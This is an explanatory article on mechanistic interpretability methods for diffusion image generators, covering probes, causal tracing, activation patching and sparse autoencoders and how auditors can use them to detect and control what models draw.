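# Mechanistic interpretability of diffusion models for auditing and controlling image generators

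## How diffusion image generators work and why auditors look inside them

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. Most people use one by typing a description, called the prompt, and waiting some seconds for a picture. Microsoft's current image generator works this way, and so do the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, whose files anyone can download. While turning noise into a picture, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, some of which correspond to things a person would recognise, such as a human figure or the layout of a scene.

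Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network from such numbers to understand its internal mechanisms. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) defines the field by this aim. Engineers use it to change what a generator draws. Auditors use it to learn things that a sample of finished pictures may not show. An auditor here is anyone who has to judge what a generator can produce, such as a regulator, a platform that hosts models, or a company's own safety staff.

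### From prompt to picture

Suppose someone asks Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that researchers still use for much of their work, for "a red bicycle against a brick wall". A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into 77 lists of 768 numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word, with filler in the unused places. A random number generator then fills a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. This grid is the latent, a compressed form of the image. It holds 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the finished picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours. This smaller size is why most diffusion models work on latents.

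The denoising network takes in the noisy latent, the encoded prompt and the number of the current step, and estimates the noise in the latent. A short piece of ordinary code, the sampler, removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes through the network again. Each pass is one denoising step, and the number of steps is adjustable. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) used 28 steps with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used four with SDXL-Turbo, a fast model. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into the pixels of the bicycle image.

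Left to itself, the network follows the prompt rather loosely. Most systems therefore run it twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a noise prediction and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 1$, the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged. At around $w = 7$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it pushes the image much further in the direction that the prompt shifts the prediction.

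The network acquires its skill by practising on spoiled pictures. During training, engineers compress a real image into its latent $z_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until only noise remains. The network receives $z_t$, the caption and $t$, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,000 noise levels, but generating an image uses only a few dozen of them.

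The same equation gives auditors something useful. Anyone who has the noisy latent and the network's noise prediction can solve for the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

If a number in the latent has a clean value of 1.0 and noise of −0.5, with $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, its noisy value is 0.2. If the network predicts the noise as −0.4, the resulting estimate of the clean value is about 0.87, close to the true 1.0. An auditor can compute this estimate for the whole grid at any step and decode it to preview the finished image. Early previews are blurry because many different pictures are still compatible with the noisy latent.

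Newer models often use a variant called flow matching. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes one. Training usually mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the difference $v = \epsilon - z_0$. The preview is then $\hat z_0 = z_t - t\hat v$. Little changes for an auditor, because each step still has a noisy latent and an estimate of the finished image.

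### What there is to look at

Denoising networks come in two main designs. The older one, the U-Net, is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the grid. The latent passes down through blocks that shrink the grid, through a middle block, and up through blocks that enlarge it, with shortcuts connecting the down blocks to the up blocks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use U-Nets. The other design, the diffusion transformer, cuts the latent into small patches and processes them as a sequence through a stack of similar blocks, much as a language model processes words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use diffusion transformers.

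In a U-Net, the prompt enters through cross-attention. For every region of the image, a cross-attention layer computes a weight for each word and mixes in information from the words in proportion to their weights. A map of the weights for "bicycle" shows roughly where the bicycle is forming. Stable Diffusion 3.5 handles image patches and words in one joint attention operation, which also computes word-to-region weights.

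An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer computes for one image region at one denoising step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, so with 28 steps and 1,024 patches, a typical count, it produces close to 690,000 activations for one picture. Researchers also have more places to look than in a language model. Prakash and colleagues point out that an image generator is a chain of text encoder, repeated denoising, guidance and decoder, so a researcher can intervene in any component and at any step.

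Many users add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to the base model before they run it. A LoRA is a small file of weight changes that specialises the model for a subject, a style or a type of content. It adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 stores 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Files this small take little compute to make and are easy to share. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a single month.

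### Reading a property, finding its cause, controlling it

People who say they have found a concept inside an image generator may mean that the concept can be read from the activations, that a certain component causes it to appear in the image, or that changing the component controls it. These claims need different evidence. Yamamoto and colleagues make all three about the same model, so their study shows the differences well.

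Researchers trained a language model to answer plain questions about a picture before it was finished, using only activations from the generation in progress. The training data contained about 2.5 million pairs of questions and answers from 500,000 generations. Some questions were about details the prompt specified, and others were about details it left open, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". On 1,000 new generations, the trained model beat a vision-language model of similar size that looked at the decoded preview from the same step. It did so at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, with an especially wide gap at step 6. The same model did consistently badly without activations, or with activations shuffled between pictures, so its answers did not come from guesses about typical images.

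This is good evidence for a reading claim, but it does not establish that the denoising network uses the information in the form the classifier detects. A classifier that detects "hospital" in the activations may be responding to white walls, and the network may draw the beds in some other way. A failed reading does not prove much either, since the information may be present in a form the classifier never learned to detect.

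To support a causal claim about a component, researchers must intervene on it and check whether the image changes as predicted. Testing every component this way is slow, so Yamamoto and colleagues first ranked the components using attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how far a change in each one would shift the reader's answer. Because these estimates could be wrong, they got their causal evidence by intervening on the top-ranked components, which did change the attribute in the generated images.

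Control is more demanding still, because the change has to be reliable and leave the rest of the picture alone. The same researchers trained a LoRA to push the reader's answer towards a chosen attribute, and measured success over eight attributes while capping how much the image could change. Under the strictest cap, their method succeeded 41% of the time, against 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. Under the loosest cap, the figures were 81% and 76%. The advantage was largest under the strictest cap, where their method still failed more than half the time.

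Knowing what activates a feature can give almost no control over the generated image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied features in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. One feature responded to pictures of human figures, and when they optimised an input to activate it as strongly as possible, a human figure appeared there too. Yet adding the feature to the activations during generation produced mostly uniform grey-blue images. The best place to intervene can also vary with the image. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to put spectacles on people in SDXL-Turbo. It worked in the U-Net's downward blocks for a picture of Simba but worked best in the upward blocks for Jack Sparrow, so testing only one character would have led to the wrong conclusion about where to intervene.

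### Why finished pictures may not be enough

Companies mostly test image generators by prompting them. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI tested its whole system, including the filters, with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. Violating images got through for 1.09% of the prompts with one of its two models and 1.41% with the other. OpenAI notes that these figures apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the safeguards as configured, and do not represent ordinary traffic.

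That caveat matters a lot at the present scale of use. People now make four billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A fault in one image per million would produce 4,000 bad images a week. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would have to see about three million images without a fault, and those images would have to come from the prompts that people will actually write, which nobody has in advance. If a network represents a concept in much the same way however the user words the request, a detector on the activations could cover wordings that no tester thought of. Whether networks do this has to be tested, and the answer varies by concept.

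Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that hosting platforms also receive too many LoRAs to prompt each one and review the results, and that the reviewing can psychologically harm reviewers. Auditors cannot lawfully use this method to test for sexual images of children in the United States and elsewhere, because even trying to generate them is illegal. Prompting can also miss a concept that engineers have tried to remove, when the model no longer shows the concept but still encodes it.

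In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. The images were already circulating by then, and testers cannot lawfully run some of the prompts that would have exposed the fault earlier.

Auditors also look inside generators because a system that recognises early what an image will show can stop or redirect the generation. A filter on finished pictures acts only after the computation is over, whereas the reader that Yamamoto and colleagues built could answer questions about the final image at step 6 of 28.

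### Why many audits should still start with outputs

Harm comes from people making, seeing or sharing an image, not from the activations inside a model. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar point when they write that capability is not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation. Whether a LoRA file counts as harmful depends on how people will use it and on what a platform tolerates. A platform may, for example, accept some adult content but nothing that involves minors. They therefore asked only whether someone had trained a LoRA directly on harmful material, which leaves out harm that arises when users combine several files that each look harmless.

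Users also reach the denoising network only through a product with filters before and after it, and only tests of outputs cover the whole product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives an example from tests with outside red-teamers, people hired to break the safeguards. With filters on prompts and images alone, the system avoided output that violated policy in 95.5% of cases and did not wrongly refuse in 94.1%. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. An auditor could not discover that trade-off by studying the image model's activations, because it arises elsewhere in the product.

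Looking inside a generator also takes more work than testing its outputs. An output test needs only a list of prompts and a human or automatic judge, and it works on generators of any design. Yamamoto and colleagues needed half a million generations for training, and a separate reader for each of the three steps they examined. Szokalski and Modrzejewski spent about 12 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors to study one layer of a small model, even though they could reuse features that others had already extracted.

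The methods are also at an early stage. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their results by eye because the field has no accepted metric for whether a person can interpret a feature. Prakash and colleagues describe the available methods as fragmented and tied to particular architectures. Researchers also check internal readings against outputs. In the Yamamoto study, answers counted as correct when an automatic judge found them consistent with the finished image.

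These objections mean that a company should test outputs first if it can lawfully generate the content in question and wants to know how its product behaves. They matter much less when nobody is allowed to make the test image, or when a platform receives more models than it can test with prompts. They are also weak for rare faults, which a prompt list of any practical size will probably miss.

### What access each method needs

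| Access | What an auditor can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts; inspect and count finished images | How the whole product behaves on the tested prompts |
| Activations, to read | Run detectors during generation; decode a preview at each step | Claims that a property is readable |
| Activations, to read and change | Switch components off, swap activations, add directions, compare the images | Claims about causes and control |
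| Weights | All of the above; compare a LoRA with its base model; retrain or edit the model | All three kinds of claim, and tests of permanent changes |

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and record its activations, so access to the weights includes the other kinds of access. But a company could let an outside auditor attach detectors to a running model, or even alter its activations, without handing over any files. An auditor who holds the weights may also choose not to look at the outputs. For example, Suriyakumar and colleagues have the base model and the LoRA, but they stop before the decoder and see neither the training data nor any picture.

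### Which leading generators are diffusion models

Microsoft is the most explicit of the leading companies about using diffusion. Its model card describes MAI-Image-2.6 as a diffusion-based model with 20 billion parameters. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model ranked second in August 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between competing images. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the faster Flash version has 1105 points, level with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and five ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro. Diffusion remains competitive. But Microsoft offers the model through its own services, Azure AI Foundry and MAI Playground, where outsiders can see the images it generates but not its activations.

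Google's documentation has become less informative about how its image generators work. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) calls that generator a latent diffusion model. The company's newer image models belong to the Gemini family and carry the product name Nano Banana. The architecture entry in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) likewise refers readers to Gemini 3 Flash, and does not state whether the model uses diffusion. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google began switching its Google Pics editor to a newer version of Nano Banana on 16 November.

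OpenAI's 2025 addendum contrasts its earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the image generator in GPT-4o, which is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece in sequence, as a language model produces text. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers training data, safeguards and test results but not the architecture, so it would be a guess to say that the newer models are also autoregressive.

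Open weights remove this uncertainty, because anyone who downloads a model can examine its design. Some open image models don't use diffusion, though. In November 2026 NVIDIA released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research and evaluation, and that model generates image tokens autoregressively before a decoder turns them into pixels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). Open models can also be small. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. An auditor without a data centre could run experiments on a model of that size.

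An outside auditor knows that interpretability methods for diffusion models apply in principle to MAI-Image-2.6, but cannot use them without Microsoft's cooperation. For the current Google and OpenAI models, the auditor does not know whether these methods apply. An autoregressive generator also has activations that researchers can probe and steer, but it has no denoising steps and no preview of the whole image computed from predicted noise, so researchers would need to rebuild any method that depends on either.

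Research has focused on models with open weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. A result on the smallest of these may not hold for a transformer with 20 billion. Open models also matter in their own right, not only as stand-ins for closed ones, because people download them, specialise them with LoRAs and run them on their own machines, where they can remove any safety filter that came with the files.

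## Finding which layers and steps carry a concept

To detect or change a concept inside a generator, an auditor first has to choose a layer and a step. A 28-step generation with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 672 combinations of block and step, and a detector or edit that works well at one may work badly at another. Researchers narrow the choice by reading and changing the activations at many of these combinations and comparing the results. They developed most of their methods on U-Nets in 2022 and 2023, so an auditor of a newer model also needs to know which methods work on diffusion transformers.

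### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier so simple that it can only weight the numbers in an activation and add them up. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $a$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers keep the probe simple on purpose. A large classifier could work out the property by itself from whatever the layer contains, and its success would then reveal little about what the network had computed.

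Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, probed the first version of Stable Diffusion for the depth of a scene and the outline of its main object. The model had been trained only on two-dimensional images. They generated images in 15 steps and used existing vision models to label the depth and main object in the finished images. They then trained a separate probe at every step for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers, where image regions exchange information. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of the areas, so 1.0 is a perfect match. On 371 test images, probes in the upsampling half of the U-Net averaged 0.84 at step 5 and 0.85 at step 15.

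An activation here has up to 1,280 numbers, so a classifier could fit patterns that arise by chance. To check for this, the researchers trained the same probes on a network with random weights, where the best score was 0.30. They also note that the picture decoded at an early step still looks like noise to a person. This comparison makes the probe look somewhat better than it should, because they decoded the noisy latent. Decoding the estimate of the clean latent would have given a clearer preview.

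To test whether the network uses this information, they shifted each object's outline by about 100 pixels in both directions. Then, during the first five steps only, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. The object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69. Without the intervention, the score was 0.46, because the old and new positions overlap. The representation therefore influences where the object appears, though the match is far from exact.

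Probing needs only activations and labels, so it also works on diffusion transformers. The reader that Yamamoto and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses a similar idea but is much larger. The 2023 advice about where to probe does not carry over, because diffusion transformers are stacks of similar blocks with no upsampling half.

### The bottleneck that transformers lack

The middle block is an obvious place to look in a U-Net. In the first Stable Diffusion, the grid there shrinks to 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, so one position covers a 64 by 64 pixel patch of the finished picture. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues named the activations in this block h-space and found that adding a fixed direction to them could change an attribute, such as a smile, across many faces. The shortcuts can also carry information around the middle block, so a concept missing from h-space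 may still be elsewhere in the network.

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck block like the U-Net's, because their grid of image patches never shrinks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAIRFLOW* that methods built on h-space or on separate cross-attention maps do not transfer directly to models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. In these models' joint attention, image patches and words influence each other, so researchers can't isolate a single layer where the prompt enters. Auditors have to search for the layers that carry a concept.

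### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the components through which a word in the prompt takes effect. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from language models to Stable Diffusion. They ran each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model received a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", and the researchers saved its activations.
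2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the encoded words "Van Gogh", and the style disappeared from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but copied one layer's activations from the clean run at every step. If the style came back, that layer carried it.

They judged the result by CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits a caption, and used human ratings to set the threshold for success.

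The layers that restored an attribute were scattered across the U-Net and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle block mattered only for actions. Most cross-attention layers did not matter, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt enters the network through them. They restored each layer at all steps at once, so their results don't show at which steps a layer matters.

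The result was much more localized in the text encoder. For every attribute, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, restored the picture. The researchers then rewrote one matrix in that layer so that a phrase such as "Van Gogh" produced the output of another phrase. The edit took under a second and removed the style, but the same edit in any of the 11 later layers did not remove it.

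An auditor can apply the same procedure to transformers but cannot assume that it will find concepts in the same places. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev use an additional text encoder of a different type, and nothing in the 2023 study suggests that this encoder also has a single decisive layer. For the U-Net, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Basu and others moved from mapping how attributes are spread out to finding a small fraction of layers with especially strong control over objects, style or facts.

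### Patching one generation with another

Adding noise to a word can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement activations from a second, ordinary generation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used it to find where FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 attach gender and race to pictures of people at work.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a face of a male firefighter" (the source) and "a photo of a face of a female firefighter" (the target).
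2. Generate both pictures from the same random noise, so that pose, lighting and background stay roughly alike. Save the target's activations.
3. Generate the source picture again from the same noise. At one layer, during the early steps, replace the activations of the image patches with those saved from the target. Leave the activations of the words alone.
4. Let all later layers and steps run normally, and decode the picture.
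5. Measure how close the patched picture has come to the target picture.

For the last step the researchers used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and gave layer $l$ the score

$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(x_l^{\text{patched}}, x^{\text{target}})$$

Suppose the unpatched source picture is at a distance of 0.50 from the target. If patching layer 18 reduces the distance to 0.30 and patching layer 10 reduces it to 0.48, the scores (one minus the distance) are 0.70 and 0.52. The source and target, made from the same noise, already score 0.50 without a patch, so the useful figures are the gains over that score, 0.20 and 0.02. FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks, so testing each one on a single pair of prompts takes 59 generations, including the source and target pictures. The researchers averaged over many pairs.

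In FLUX.1-dev, the averaged scores peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3 the peaks were less distinct, and the researchers picked layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. At layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev, the image patches attended most strongly to the word for the attribute. Layer 26 showed little attention activity, so a search based on attention alone would have missed it.

An auditor who copies this procedure may want to change two parts of it. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer also scores well if the patch carries over the target's background or pose. A classifier for the attribute would be more specific. The researchers also patched only the first 30% of the process, assuming that gender and race form early. This saves time but could miss a concept that the network adds later.

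### The moment depends on the concept

Researchers have known since 2022 that the prompt matters most near the start of denoising. *eDiff-I* (2022) reports that replacing the prompt during the last 7% of denoising left the picture the same, while replacing it within the first 40% changed the picture completely. According to *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), the prompt acts mainly while the network forms the overall shapes, and most of its influence comes from the marker that closes the encoded prompt. Swapping the closing markers of "a blue bird" and "a brown chair" also swapped the objects in the pictures. Someone who reads only the activations at the word "bird" could therefore miss much of the information about the object.

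In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) use prompt switching to measure how late in generation a single concept can still be introduced. They start with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at a chosen step switch to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the finished picture is old. They repeat this from 100 random starting points, discarding those where the neutral prompt already produces the concept, to estimate the probability that a switch at that step still works. Plotting one curve of this probability across 50 possible steps takes about 5,000 pictures.

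The team tested about 800 concept descriptions on five models. Season, weather, time of day and style had to be added early in generation. Age and gender could be added as late as the middle, and accessories often later. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the chance of successfully adding a physical trait fell to one half about 15 steps into a 50-step generation, and the chance for an accessory fell to one half about 23 steps in. Patching only the first 30% of the steps is therefore risky for accessories such as spectacles, which can often still be added after that point.

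When a concept is fixed also depends on the model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, both trained by flow matching, fixed most concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other three models. One of those three, PixArt-alpha, is also a transformer but was trained as an ordinary diffusion model. This suggests that the training method matters more here than the architecture, although one model is weak evidence.

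Even for one concept in one model, how early the concept must be added to the prompt depends on the rest of the scene. Sammani and colleagues found that a horse must be added to a living room earlier than a cat, and that surgical scrubs must be added earlier to a street scene than to a hospital scene. An auditor who calibrates on typical pictures could therefore act too late on unusual ones. Removal also stops working considerably earlier than insertion. If generation starts with the concept in the prompt, switching to the neutral prompt soon has no effect.

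These curves come entirely from finished pictures. They show when the prompt can still change the outcome, which narrows the range of steps worth patching. They don't show which layers carry the concept or when a detector could first read it.

### The depth depends on the concept too

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, argue that each concept has a depth at which it separates best from everything else, and call this concept-layer alignment. They worked with two text-to-video diffusion models and compared layers of the text encoder, so their layer numbers can't be used to choose layers in the denoising network. During training, their method learns to favour layers where the features specific to the concept are strong compared with the features that related, harmless prompts also activate. It then subtracts the concept's features from the activations at the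 chosen layer.

They compared this automatic choice with a manual search that tried the edit at a series of layers. The percentages are the share of video frames that still showed the concept after the edit.

| Concept | Manual search | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | layer 12: 0.0% | layer 2: 4.8% |
| Parachute | layer 8: 15.8% | layer 6: 18.4% |
| Nudity | layer 16: 4.2% | layer 18: 10.9% |

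The best layer differs between concepts in both columns, which supports the general claim. But for the dog, the two searches chose layers ten apart, and editing either one nearly eliminates it. A more detailed test on nudity makes the idea of one correct depth look even weaker. The unedited model showed nudity in 67.3% of frames. Editing any even-numbered layer from 2 to 16 cut this to 11.2% or less, but it also lowered the score for how well the video matched its prompt from 23 to 11 or below. Editing layer 18 kept the score near 19 but left nudity in 32.9% of frames, which conflicts with the 10.9% that Xie and colleagues report elsewhere for the same layer. Depth in this experiment mostly determined how much else the edit damaged, so an auditor who records only the removal rate would choose a layer where the video matches its prompt poorly.

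### What the circuit-level study measured

In language models, some researchers go beyond single layers and look for circuits, groups of components that together carry out one function. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, reports a circuit-level analysis of image generation. He trained his own network of 262 million parameters to make faces of 64 by 64 pixels, using 2,000 synthetic faces and 2,000 photographs of celebrities, instead of studying a text-to-image model. One of his reasons, that Stable Diffusion lacks explicit self-attention, is wrong. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg had probed 16 of its self-attention layers two years earlier.

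Roy measured how widely each attention head, a unit within an attention layer, spreads its weights over the image. He used this spread to assign the heads functions such as edge detection, texture analysis and semantic integration. To test the layers' causal role, he switched off groups of them and measured how much the denoising error grew. It grew by 153.8% without the middle layers and by 23.5% without the early layers of the downward half.

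This shows that the middle layers matter a great deal for denoising in this network. It doesn't show that any head detects edges, because Roy removed whole groups of layers and measured only the overall error. He acknowledges that claims about heads would require removing them one by one. The main difference he reported, that real faces need more complex circuits than synthetic ones, also disappeared over five training runs, where the ratio between the two was 1.01 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.10). The study gives auditors of Stable Diffusion or FLUX a list of things to measure, but it doesn't identify which components to examine first.

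### Two ways to choose wrongly

The layer and step with the best probe score may be a poor place to intervene. In 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that probes located the main object most accurately at the last step, but changes late in the process no longer affected its position. A detector that only has to be accurate can therefore run at the last step, but one meant to trigger a correction should run earlier.

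A successful edit does not prove that the knowledge is stored where the edit was made. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 by steering the model towards a more even mix of men and women, once at layers they had selected by patching and once at random layers. Their fairness score runs from 0, when all pictures show one group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. The score was 0.113 for the unmodified model, 0.597 with the selected layers and 0.430 with random ones. Steering at random layers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement seen with the selected layers. One likely reason is that each transformer block adds its output to a running sum, so a direction added at one layer reaches all later layers.

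The layers selected by patching did work better than random ones, so patching had found a real difference. But without the random-layer control, someone who steered at an arbitrary layer could have wrongly concluded that gender is stored there. The text-encoder edit by Basu and colleagues is more convincing evidence of location, since it failed at every other layer they tried. Even so, it shows where the name "Van Gogh" can be disconnected from the style, and the U-Net may still be able to produce that style. Researchers similarly disagree about where memorised training images are stored.

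These controls require repeating an experiment at many layers and steps, which is tedious to program by hand. DreamReader, an open-source toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, automates much of the work. The user lists the prompts, layers, steps and type of intervention in a configuration file, and the toolkit runs the combinations, ranks the locations by effect and logs the random seeds so that others can repeat the run. It also supports steering, sparse autoencoders and transferring activations between models. It did not yet support FLUX-style models when it came out in March 2026, so auditors of those models would have needed a more general tool or their own code. Its developers advise against relying on it alone for high-stakes deployment decisions, because a located feature may not capture the full causal structure of the model's behaviour.

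## Splitting activations into named features with sparse autoencoders

Auditors can use probes and patches only to test for concepts they have already chosen. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they can find concepts that nobody had thought to test for. An SAE is a small network that learns, from unlabelled activations, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People or other models name the features afterwards, and the auditor then has to check that the names fit.

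### Why single neurons mix concepts

The simplest dictionary would consist of the neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski looked at what single neurons respond to in one upsampling layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures that activated neuron 25 most were all of animals, but they included dogs, cats and bears. When the researchers optimised an input to activate this neuron, they got a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. For most of the neurons they tried, this method produced no recognisable object.

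If a network with 1,280 numbers per activation used a separate number for each concept, it could represent only 1,280 concepts. It can represent far more if each concept has its own direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers, and the directions only have to be nearly at right angles. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result that guarantees at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ directions in $d$ dimensions with no overlap greater than $\epsilon$, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. For $d = 1{,}280$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, that is about 1.8 million directions.

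According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its activations. Overlapping directions interfere with each other when many are active at once, so this only works if each region of an image contains few of the possible concepts. The hypothesis would explain why changing one neuron alters several unrelated things, since each neuron contributes to many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions.

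### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation $h$:

$$s = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative score to zero. The decoder then adds up the surviving features:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

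Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Because only $k$ features can be active at once, the SAE has to learn directions that each account for a large part of the activations in which they occur.

Instead of TopK, older SAEs use a penalty $\lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$, proportional to the sum of the strengths, so researchers have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of activations, so a busy region can use more features than a plain one.

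In a toy example, the activation is $h = (3.4, 3.7, 1.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary has six directions, each of length 1. The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each direction by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in $h$ and adding the results.

| Direction | Name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | fur | 5.0 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | whiskers | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | stripes | 2.0 |
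| (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | water | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | brick | 0.05 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | sky | −0.35 |

With $k = 2$, the SAE keeps fur and stripes. The decoder adds 5.0 times the fur direction to 2.0 times the stripes direction, which gives $(3.0, 4.0, 1.2, 1.6)$. The error is $(0.4, -0.3, 0, 0)$, exactly 0.5 times the whiskers direction. An auditor who reads only the SAE's output would therefore miss the whiskers, even though the reconstruction looks excellent: the error's squared length is 0.25, less than 1% of the activation's 29.25.

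### From activations to tested names

Researchers follow roughly the same procedure on every model:

1. Collect activations. Surkov and colleagues ran 1.5 million captions through SDXL-Turbo in a single denoising step. Each picture gave a 16 by 16 grid of activations, or 384 million activations for each block they studied.
2. Train the SAE, usually with several times more features than an activation has numbers. This can be cheap: Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, needed at most about an hour on one graphics card per SAE.
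3. Discard dead features, which never become active. An extra term in the loss can prevent most of them by making inactive features reconstruct the leftover error.
4. For each remaining feature, gather the image regions that activate it most strongly.
5. Name the feature from what those regions have in common.
6. Add or remove the feature during generation, and check whether the named thing changes in the picture.

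*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99% of features died in early attempts on FLUX.1, even though the remaining features reconstructed the activations fairly well. A few dimensions held most of the variation in the activations. Rescaling all dimensions to a similar size before training cut the share of dead features to below 30%.

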